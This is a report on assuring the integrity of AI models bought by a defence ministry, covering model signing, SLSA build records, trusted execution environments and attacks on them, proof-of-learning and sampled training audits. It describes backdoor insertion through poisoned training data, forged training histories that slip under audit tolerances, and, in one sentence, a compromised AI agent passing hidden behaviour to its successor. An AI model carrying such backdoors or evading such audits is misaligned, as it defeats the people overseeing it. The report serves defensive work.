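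The speed at which models change is a bigger obstacle. A military chip may stay in service for decades, and DMEA reviews its suppliers once a year. Frontier developers release new models many times a year and change their data and code even more often. An accreditation could cover how a developer works instead of a single model, but the developer might replace its training process before the next annual inspection.

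A model also comes from more than one site. Chip production is spread out too, which is why DMEA accredits designers and packagers as well as foundries. DMEA can list those companies, but nobody could accredit everyone who wrote a web page in the training data.

The panel's ratings suggest a more useful comparison. The first two columns below give its ratings of the risk of tampering with a custom chip at each stage, and the third adds a rough equivalent for a model.

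| Stage of making a chip | Panel's rating of tampering risk | Rough equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Choosing the data, writing the training code and training |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Reviewing the data and code |
| Making masks and wafers | Medium to low | Copying the finished weights |
| Packaging | High | Converting and quantising the weights |
| Testing after manufacture | High | Evaluation and red-teaming |
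| Configuration and programming | High | Fine-tuning for a customer and writing standing instructions |

Training belongs in the first row because it determines what the model will do, as design determines what a chip will do. A foundry faithfully reproduces an existing design. The equivalent step for a model is copying the weights, which costs almost nothing and which a signed hash protects well. A "trusted foundry for AI" that guarded only the building where the weights were stored would repeat the department's mistake of protecting the safest stage.

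### What a cleared model foundry would gain, cost and miss

A more ambitious version would move training into a cleared facility. Vetted staff would choose the post-training data, run the cluster and approve each checkpoint. The ministry would know who had access, and its government could prosecute anyone who abused that access. A long contract like GlobalFoundries' would also give the ministry some protection if the supplier decided to stop serving the armed forces.

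The clearest gain would be secrecy, which would also offer some protection against tampering. If only cleared staff ever saw the ministry's naming conventions, an outsider at a labelling firm could not use them as a trigger, but could still pick one that is easier to guess, such as the ministry's name.

A model foundry would be expensive, though nobody can say how expensive. Coleman's panel found estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding classified protections to chip manufacturing, but considered none of them credible without further analysis. A model foundry would also need its own large cluster. Requiring clearances would shut out most foreign researchers, so the foundry might fall behind commercial laboratories, as the trusted chip plants did, and the ministry's colleagues would start asking for waivers.

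A cheaper version resembles the GPS chip. A commercial developer would train the general model, and cleared staff would add the sensitive parts afterwards by fine-tuning it on the ministry's own code. This keeps the ministry's secrets from the developer and its contractors. But a chip maker can leave the military functions blank, whereas a general model's training has already shaped how it handles code. If somebody had planted a backdoor in the model, fine-tuning might not remove it, just as standard safety training failed to remove the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

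Even the full version would miss a lot, because cleared engineers would still depend on public text and open-source software, and a clearance can't rule out disloyalty. The panel's objection to the trusted foundry would also apply to the model foundry, because the people running it would be assuming that their product was sound without checking it.

The ministry could copy quantifiable assurance without building anything. A developer already logs much of what happens in a training run, and an unexplained pause between two checkpoints should prompt the same questions as one in the production of a batch of wafers. The developer may resist sharing those logs, as the chip companies did. The GPS programme required its contractors to hand over complete design files and still received files with pieces missing. The ministry's contract should therefore specify which records the developer must deliver,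 in what format, and what happens if they are incomplete.

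## Signing models and recording how they were built

The ministry can use existing formats for the records it wants. Many people also handle ordinary software before it reaches customers, and engineers have spent years building tools to show where a file came from and how it was made. Several groups are now adapting those tools to AI models. The tools work well against someone who swaps a finished file, but badly against a trusted employee who misuses permitted access.

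### Signing a model, step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a standard way to sign models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it. A model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, often split across many files, and settings and templates that control how software feeds text to the model. The developer's signing program hashes each file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the whole list once. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

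*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only a model's weights, which lets anyone edit the templates. Signing the full folder, and checking it when the model runs, would have blocked the attack in that paper, but developers rarely do this on open model hubs.

The developer also needs a key to sign with. A company that keeps one secret key for years has to guard it the whole time, because a thief could use it to sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids this by using each key once. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and logs in through an existing account, which may belong to an employee or to an automated training job. Sigstore's certificate authority confirms the login and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that account. The program signs the manifest and discards the secret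 key. It then sends the hash, signature and certificate to a public log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can alter old ones.

To check the model, the ministry hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. It then verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate names the account it expects. Without that last step, the others would be almost worthless, because an attacker can tamper with a model and then validly sign it in their own name.

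Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the public log is meant to stop a rogue insider from secretly releasing a model under the company's name. The insider can still sign a model, but anyone can see the log entry. This only helps if somebody checks the log, so Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to monitor it for their own identities. The ministry also has to trust the certificate authority and the company that handles the login. If it doesn't want to trust them, the OpenSSF standard allows a private Sigstore service or an ordinary long-lived key. Only people with access to a private log can see a rogue signature in it, so the ministry should ask for access.

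Large models take time to check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion parameters would take around four and a half hours. Hashing many files at once takes less time, and Gan and Ghodsi ran the calculation up to 269 times faster on graphics chips. Speed matters because the ministry should repeat the check each time it loads the model. A single check at download doesn't protect a file that then sits on the ministry's servers for a year.

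### Which swaps a signature catches

If an intruder or a member of the hub's staff replaces the weights there with a backdoored copy, the ministry will notice and reject the file, unless the culprit can also sign as the developer.

A swap inside the developer is harder to catch. An insider might replace the approved checkpoint with a copy fine-tuned to overlook the ministry's security flaw. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing each model just before publication. If the swap happened before then, the developer would unknowingly sign the wrong weights.

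The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, warns of this attack. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. If nobody was supposed to change the weights in between, both signatures should cover the same hashes. A careful developer would also have its training software sign every checkpoint as it saves it, and refuse to resume from one without a valid signature. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes interns who corrupted a checkpoint so that a colleague's training job restarted from damaged weights. Signed checkpoints would have exposed the corruption, provided the interns couldn't use the signing account.

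An attacker could also replace the new version of the model with an old one that has a known weakness, and the old version's signature would still be valid. The contract should therefore name the hash of the agreed version as well as the account that signs it. If the ministry sends its requests to the developer's servers, it never holds the weights and can't hash them, so it would need evidence from the hardware that runs the service instead.

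A signature would not stop the engineer who wants to add 300 poisoned code reviews to the post-training data. If her reviewer sees nothing wrong, the developer trains on them and correctly signs the resulting weights as its own. Google (2025) promises that users can trust a signed model as long as the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. That claim is too strong for the ministry's purposes, because the engineer can poison the data without compromising any infrastructure.

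### A signed account of the build

A signature over the weights supports only what CoSAI calls an integrity claim, that nobody has changed the file since a named party signed it. CoSAI distinguishes this from a provenance claim, that a given process made the model from given inputs, and a property claim, such as a score on a particular test. A buyer decides whose claims to believe and stops believing any party it catches lying. This rule is reasonable for a company choosing among suppliers, but a defence ministry may discover a lie only after it has caused damage.

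Software companies increasingly make provenance claims using SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a graded specification for recording how software was built and for protecting the build. The record identifies the finished file by its hash and lists the platform that built it, the build process and the main inputs. For a model, the "build" would be a training run, and the record would list the training code, settings, datasets and resulting weights. SLSA version 1.2 has one set of levels for the build and a newer set for the source code, which SLSA's *Source* describes in detail.

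| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform automatically records how it made the file. The record may be unsigned and is easy to forge. | The developer keeps its code in a version-control system, which gives each version its own identifier. |
| 2 | A hosted platform, not somebody's own computer, produces and signs the record. | The system preserves the history of changes and records who made each one and when. |
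| 3 | The platform keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps that users control. | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules, such as compulsory tests. |
| 4 | No such level yet | Two trusted people must agree to every change to protected code. |

The step from SLSA build level 2 to level 3 matters most for insider risk. At level 2, forging a record takes a deliberate attack, though it may be easy. At level 3, an engineer who controls the training script can't access the key that signs the record, so she can't simply write a false one. The platform's administrators could still tamper with the record, and SLSA treats them as trusted.

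Even at level 3, the record may leave things out. SLSA requires a complete list of the settings that users supply, but only a "best effort" at listing everything the build fetches. In a training run, the missing entry could be the dataset with the poisoned reviews. The ministry should therefore ask for a complete list of training data, whatever SLSA level the supplier claims.

The source track fits code better than data because its fourth level depends on reviewers who can see and understand each change, and nobody can read a change that adds five million examples. SLSA also defines a "trusted person" as a human, so two copies of a model approving each other's code doesn't count as a two-person review. However, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. This exemption is meant for simple automation that no one person can influence. An AI agent that takes instructions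 from one engineer, or from a web page it reads, would be a poor candidate, so the ministry should ask whether any agent has such an exemption.

SLSA also allows pseudonyms instead of legal names, because open-source projects often judge contributors by their past work. An accurate record might therefore have credited "Jia Tan" with changes to xz Utils. A ministry that asks who built a model can get a list of accounts from a SLSA record, but the developer still has to match those accounts with vetted people.

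SLSA also doesn't protect customers from a company that deliberately makes malicious software, and a product's level doesn't cover the outside packages it uses. A model could come from a level 3 training platform that runs thousands of packages with no SLSA level.

### Common formats and lists of ingredients

Companies need a common format to check each other's records automatically. SLSA recommends one called in-toto. An in-toto attestation identifies one or more files by hash and adds a signed statement about them, for example that a certain job produced these weights from that dataset. The format doesn't prescribe what the statement contains, but SLSA specifies what it must contain for each SLSA level. OpenSSF's model signatures use the same format.

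A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components, data and tools that went into a product. The two main standards for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI with fields for models, datasets and training settings. SLSA compares a bill of materials to a food ingredients label, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable. Without such rules, a list may be only what somebody typed into a form. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and links it to evidence. The ministry could require the same markings so its auditors would know which entries rest on the supplier's word.

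In the case of the poisoned reviews, a good bill of materials would list the engineer's dataset with its correct hash, and the build record would show who added it and who approved it. Both records would be accurate, but the ministry couldn't tell from them that the dataset was poisoned. If somebody later discovered the poison, investigators could use the records to find the engineer's account and every other model trained on the same file. OpenSSF wants to automate that search by feeding such records into GUAC, a tool that maps how software components depend on each other. The risk of being traced might also deter an engineer who values her career, though probably not one who plans to leave the country.

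### Two ways to enforce the records

A record is of little use if nobody checks it before the model goes into service. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before entering a trusted system. The gate looks for two sets of signed claims:

- **Training claims** cover the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the code, the software environment, the main training settings, the chips and drivers, and the run itself, with its start and end times and the hashes of its logs and outputs.
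- **Release claims** cover the model's identity, its file format, any code packed in with the weights, the results of malware scans, basic test results, and the permissions the model needs, such as access to the internet.

The gate can allow a file, block it or quarantine it for a person to examine, and it records why. In the worked example, a team downloads a model that has no named signer and comes in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. An organisation with a sandbox can open the model there and block it if it tries to contact an outside server.

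Some of the training claims would contain only the hash of a setting, which may help protect trade secrets. The developer could commit to the exact settings without showing them to the ministry, and an auditor could later check the original settings against the hash.

Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works. Their paper is a position statement with a plan to test the gate against three attacks: a malicious software package, a model file that runs hidden code, and a backdoored model. They accept that the gate can't reliably recognise a backdoored model. The poisoned code reviews would pass all 12 claims, since the dataset is approved, the code is genuine and the file format is safe.

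Developers usually write their own records. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a working training service that acts as a neutral observer. A customer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but can't run its own code on the service. The service trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto attestation and a CycloneDX bill of materials. The customer can't omit a dataset from these records without finding a flaw in the service. Anyone with the service's public key can check the result.

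Producing the records took about 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per run, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That added about 3% to the shortest runs and less than 0.2% to the longest. The tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, so they don't establish how long the process would take for a frontier model. Hashing a frontier model's data and weights alone could take hours, though that would add little to a training run that lasts months.

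The greater drawback is that the service accepts only a few approved kinds of small training job in one framework, TensorFlow, because customers who could run their own code might falsify the records. Frontier developers constantly rewrite their training code and would not accept such limits. They could still divide duties the same way, by having a separate team run the recording system and preventing training engineers from changing it. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency might back a service like theirs, which would give the ministry an observer other than the developer. They acknowledge that the service would not stop poisoned data in a valid format.

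### How far adoption has come

By late 2026, any developer could sign its models, but few did so routinely. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, a Google-owned data-science site, that signs models automatically as users upload them. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing the system as though it were in use. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental in *Signature verification*.

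These signatures can show who published a model without showing how it was made. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Customers check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so they learn that NVIDIA published this copy, but not how Meta made it. Kaggle's prototype signs with the uploader's account, so someone who tampered with a model before uploading it would also get a valid signature.

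Published records of how developers made their models are scarcer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Only 29.6% named the model they were built from, and 7.1% named any training dataset. Most of those models are hobby projects or minor variants, so the figures are weak evidence about the best developers, but they do show that a ministry can't count on finding such information by default. Ordinary software is not fully signed either. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of nearly 5.9 billion recorded code changes, and the developers who sign tend to be unusually careful about security.

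Outsiders have difficulty telling what frontier developers do internally. If a developer sells access to a model without releasing the weights, customers would see no difference whether it signed every checkpoint or none. People from these companies have helped write the standards. Maruseac has moved from Google to OpenAI, and an Anthropic employee co-chaired CoSAI's technical committee in 2025. Their involvement doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic signs its own checkpoints, let alone that it would share the records with a customer.

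The standards also need more work. A model that goes through many stages can end up with dozens of separate signature files, which OpenSSF calls "attestation sprawl". The next major version of its standard is supposed to combine them. One proposal would put each statement on its own line of a single document, but someone could then delete an unfavorable line, so the group was still looking for a better design in July 2026.

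### When the tools are compromised

All these records come from software that an attacker may have tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. Thompson described how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have spotted this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, and could not detect the changes by reading the source.

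A build record for that compiler would list the right source code, tools and output. The same could happen in the ministry's case if an attacker altered the library that feeds data into the training run. The recording software would correctly record the approved dataset's hash, and the library would then mix in 300 poisoned code reviews. The record would list the approved data and the library's version, the signature would be valid, and nobody inspecting the approved dataset would find anything wrong.

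Something similar happened to the network-software company SolarWinds, in an attack discovered in 2020. Intruders compromised its build platform and planted a program that inserted malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then signed the results and sent them to its customers as normal updates. SLSA's higher levels should make such an attack harder by isolating each build and protecting the signing key. They can't remove the need to trust the platform, because someone also had to build the platform's own software.

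A compromised AI agent that helps build its successor could pass on hidden behaviour much as Thompson's compiler did, even if the developer later deletes the original model.

### Why rebuilding doesn't settle it

Software engineers can defend against many of these attacks by building the program twice. In a reproducible build, unrelated parties compile the same source on their own machines and compare the files. If every bit matches, an attacker would have had to compromise all of them in the same way. David A. Wheeler adapted the idea to Thompson's attack by proposing to compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare that output with the suspect compiler. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, are now reproducible.

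A training run is not exactly reproducible, since two honest runs with the same code and data end in different weights. Repeating a full run would also be very expensive, and few developers would give their code and data to several independent parties. Checking selected parts of a run may be more practical. But if the dataset was poisoned, even a perfect repetition would train the same bad behavior into the model.

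Shorter steps at the end of the process look more promising. Liu and Tsai studied quantisation, which converts weights to lower precision and is often done by someone other than the original developer. They examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face. By a generous count, 148 made the original weights and any calibration data needed available. None recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion with confidence.

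The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. They could reproduce one using only the published instructions. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision chosen for each block of weights, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor. Fixing the compiler setting in advance had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they tested. They also recalculated the calibration data, a file of statistics that guides the rounding, from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were around 0.005%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

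A close match is not enough, because an attacker could hide changes among small differences that the ministry accepted as harmless. Liu and Tsai found that tampering spread evenly over as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for normal variation, and that a carefully aimed edit could escape their statistical test entirely. The ministry should ask its supplier to sign the original weights, the calibration file and the exact conversion settings together. Its own engineers could then repeat the conversion and expect an identical file. A mismatch would reveal tampering during conversion, but the check would miss a backdoor already in the original weights, because both files would contain it.

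## Checking that the recorded training run produced these weights

The ministry can repeat a conversion to confirm that its file came from the developer's original weights, but this doesn't show how the developer made those weights. Its only evidence of that is the training record, a signed claim that certain code and data produced weights with a certain hash. If a training engineer secretly fine-tuned the finished model to overlook one kind of security flaw, then entered the hash of the altered weights in the record, the developer would sign a false record with no missing entries or inconsistencies.

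An auditor can check the record by asking for a processor's signature on the run, repeating parts of the run, or asking for a mathematical proof. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on models far smaller than those at the frontier.

### A record that the processor signs

A trusted execution environment isolates a computation so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change its memory. Intel's version for servers, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When somebody starts the virtual machine, the processor computes a hash of the software loaded into it, called the measurement. When the training program inside the virtual machine finishes, it outputs hashes of its data, settings and finished weights. The processor binds these hashes to the measurement, and a small Intel program signs them together with a key that traces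 back to Intel.

The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of training software it has already reviewed. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches, that software ran on a genuine processor and reported those hashes. This would expose the engineer's secret fine-tuning. If he did it outside the protected environment, he would have no signature for the altered weights, and if he did it inside, the signed report would include the hash of his extra dataset.

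Most of the arithmetic in training happens on accelerators, not on the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode. In this mode, the accelerator signs a report on its firmware and settings, then sets up encryption keys with the protected virtual machine so that outsiders can't read or alter the traffic between them.

The training data is harder to protect because it is usually too big for protected memory and stays on an ordinary disk. Somebody who controls the machine could supply a clean file for hashing and a poisoned one for training. To prevent this, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, hash each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. Their system instead turns each record *d*, together with its position in the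 dataset, into a very large number *h*, and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so an honest run always produces the same H. If someone changes a record, drops it or moves it to another position, H changes.

The team used this system to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, on a single H100. The run took 425 minutes with record-keeping and 401 without. Fine-tuning three larger models, the biggest with 8 billion weights, took at most 2.3% longer with record-keeping. The comparison runs also used a trusted execution environment, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the environment itself.

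Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows training. They trained models of 41 billion and about 43 billion weights on one server with eight B200 accelerators. Confidential mode made training 10% to 13% slower in a standard number format. In a more compact format, the 41-billion-weight model took 24% longer to train. All of the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between accelerators. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested speed and assumed the protection was secure.

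A developer with a demanding government customer might accept a 13% delay. The bigger obstacle is that frontier training runs on thousands of servers. On the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode stops accelerators in different servers from exchanging data directly, so every transfer must go through the main processors at both ends. Chantasantitam and colleagues left training across several machines to future work.

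The hardware is improving. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system encrypts all connections among the 72 accelerators and 36 main processors in a rack, according to VentureBeat. A session at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 covered NVIDIA's method for extending this protection to several machines. But a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,400 such racks, and there appears to be no published test of attested training near that scale.

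### Linking the steps and watching them run

A signed report on training doesn't cover the stages before and after it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links the stages in a chain. Software at each stage hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the result with a key from the trusted execution environment. Each signed report also contains the hash of the previous stage's report, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to the cleaned data and see if a stage is missing. The reports go into a log that nobody can edit unnoticed.

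The three researchers, all at Intel, tested Atlas by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. But it did not yet cover the accelerators, and Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that it hashes whole files, so somebody could change the data between hashing and training.

Another weakness of the measurement is that it describes the software only as it was at launch. An attacker who exploited a flaw in a training library during the run could replace the weights in memory, and the signed report would still look valid. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a later system, EVOLVE, which modifies a program so that nearly every write to memory goes through a small monitor. The monitor checks whether the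 operation the user requested is the one writing the output, and it also checks jumps between parts of the program. The signed report then includes four flags, which confirm that the operation started, that it finished, and that the monitor saw no forbidden writes or jumps.

EVOLVE's designers tested it under conditions very different from a training run, using small classifiers of up to 29 megabytes that answered requests on an ordinary processor. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The monitor also can't detect what an accelerator writes to its own memory, where the weights are during training.

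### When the suspect holds the machine

All these systems depend on the signing key staying secret. In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that could extract such keys from server processors. Each attack requires someone with physical access to the machine to fit a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can learn from the repetitions. WireTap observed the memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirected it. Both worked only with DDR4 memory, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5. Attackers don't need a state's budget, since the Battering RAM board cost less than €50 and the TEE.fail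 equipment less than $1,000.

*TEE.fail* most seriously undermines the idea of a signed training record. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took signing keys from Intel machines that had Intel's fully trusted status. They could then sign any report without using a protected environment. They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running work on unprotected accelerators. The engineer who altered the ministry's model could use such a key to sign a report that paired his weights with the approved code and data. If an auditor sent a fresh challenge to check that the report was new, he could sign a valid answer to that too.

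Intel (2025) considers these attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption and advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected. That is reasonable advice for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, because the company guards the building and the trusted execution environment protects the bank's data from hackers and remote administrators. The advice suits the ministry less well, because the people with access to the machines may be the ones it wants to check. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, notes that a data centre's maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. PAL\*M, Atlas and EVOLVE all exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover.

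A full repair is unlikely soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. There are partial defences. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. A customer can also accept signatures only from specific processors it knows are in a secure building.

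The ministry should therefore ask who has physical access to the servers. If the developer rents them from a cloud company and its own staff can't enter the data centre, a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice there. If the developer owns the data centre, a processor's signature is still useful against someone who can attack only through software, but it is weak evidence that the company itself was honest.

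### Repeating part of the run

An auditor can avoid relying on the developer's processors by doing some of the training again. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and logs the data used between them, signatures of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the logged data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test as a formula:

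d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the checkpoint the auditor starts from, xᵢ is the logged data, and g is the training procedure. The distance d between the auditor's result and the developer's next checkpoint, θᵢ₊₁, must not exceed a tolerance, ε. The original experiments used image classifiers, the largest with about 25 million weights.

The auditor needs the tolerance because repeating a genuine training run doesn't give exactly the same weights. But a forger can invent a history of steps so small that each one passes, whatever data is recorded in the log. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) demonstrated forgeries of this kind using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. It concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

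Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes in mind, where a thief has somebody else's finished weights and needs a false training history for them. The engineer in the ministry's case is in a similar position because he needs a history that ends with his altered weights. If he could spread the alteration over 1,000 segments, each could be off by almost the tolerance, ε, in the same direction. The total change might then approach 1,000ε without any segment failing the check.

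*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method called proof-of-training-data that makes forgery harder. The developer must commit in advance to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so it can't choose the seed afterwards to suit a forged record. The auditor also tests for memorization, because a model predicts a document unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the log places a document in the latest segment but the model doesn't predict it unusually well, the developer probably didn't train on it.

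These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. The experiments used GPT-2 and saved checkpoints from the open Pythia models, the largest with about a billion weights. The memory test is good at exposing data that the developer falsely claims to have used. It is much less useful against a small amount of data added in secret, because the auditor doesn't have those documents and can't test whether the model memorized them. A few hundred poisoned code reviews would probably go undetected unless the auditor repeated the segment of training that contained them.

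### Getting the same numbers twice

If an honest repetition gave exactly the same weights, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero, leaving forgers no margin to exploit. Rounding prevents an exact match because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer that keeps only three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Accelerators keep more digits, but they split each sum among thousands of small units, and the order of addition can vary between runs and between types of chip.

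An auditor with the same chips and software as the developer can often force the calculations to run in a fixed order, though this slows them somewhat. Matching results is harder when the chips differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method for this case. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds after each intermediate step, which removes most of the differences between chips. Where a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it in opposite directions, the developer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA accelerator, but the largest model tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

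Reinforcement learning complicates this check because the model trains on its own answers. If the auditor's copy words one answer differently, the rest of the rerun uses different training data. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights the same question 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed mainly because the server processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which it added numbers. After the researchers rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

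These results suggest that a developer could make its training runs exactly repeatable if it designed its training software for this from the start. There appears to be no public case of an outside auditor repeating any segment of a frontier run.

Storing checkpoints is another expense. To resume training exactly, an auditor needs the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, which together take about 14 bytes per weight in a common set-up. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would occupy 14 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would occupy 14 petabytes. The developer could save fewer checkpoints, but the segments between them would be longer. Unless the auditor could repeat the training exactly, small differences would have more time to grow, so the auditor would need a looser tolerance.

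### How many segments to check

Nobody will pay to repeat an entire frontier run, so the auditor has to choose a sample. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments, somebody altered five of them, and the auditor repeats 100 chosen at random. The auditor misses the tampering only if all five altered segments are among the 900 that it doesn't repeat. The chance of that is

900/1000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59

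The auditor therefore has about a 41% chance of picking at least one altered segment. If somebody altered only one, the chance is 10%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of altered segments, assuming that repeating an altered segment always reveals the change.

| Segments repeated | 1 altered | 5 altered | 20 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 300 | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
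| 450 | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating, such as a developer skipping a tenth of its training to save money, but bad at catching an insider who needs to alter only one segment. Repeating 100 segments takes about a tenth of the computing used in the original run, so auditing a $100 million run this way would cost about $10 million and still leave that insider a 90% chance of escaping detection.

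The auditor can do better by prioritizing some segments. An attacker has good reason to insert a backdoor late, when little training remains to weaken it, and post-training usually needs much less computing than pre-training. The ministry could ask that an auditor repeat every segment of post-training, any segment that followed an unexplained pause or a sudden change in the model's performance, and a random sample of the rest.

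The developer must hand over the hashes of all its checkpoints before the auditor reveals which segments it will repeat. Otherwise the developer could prepare a clean history for just those segments. The end of each segment must have the same hash as the start of the next, and the end of the last must match the weights that the ministry receives. An engineer who swapped the weights after training would then leave either mismatched hashes or a final segment that the auditor couldn't reproduce. An auditor who always repeated the last segment would catch the swap without relying on chance.

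### Proof without disclosure

To repeat a segment, the auditor needs the developer's code, data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets. The developer could keep these private by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets a reader verify, without seeing the inputs, that somebody carried out a computation correctly.

The developer first publishes hashes, or similar commitments, that fix the dataset, the starting weights and the finished weights. Software then translates each addition and multiplication in the training run into equations that hold only if the arithmetic is right. Checking them one at a time would take too long, so many proof systems combine them into a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 5x + 2. One wrong step in training produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is a billion can agree at no more than a billion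 values of x. If the auditor picks x at random from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of passing. The developer mixes in random numbers so that the auditor learns nothing about the data from the answers.

Such a proof covers every step of the run, so nobody has to rely on a sample or trust the processor. But the developer needs a lot of computing power to produce it. The EVOLVE paper by Chantasantitam and colleagues cites proving times of 518 to 4,200 times the original training time for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Their PAL\*M paper cites about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, a small image classifier. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a frontier model has many thousands of times as many weights.

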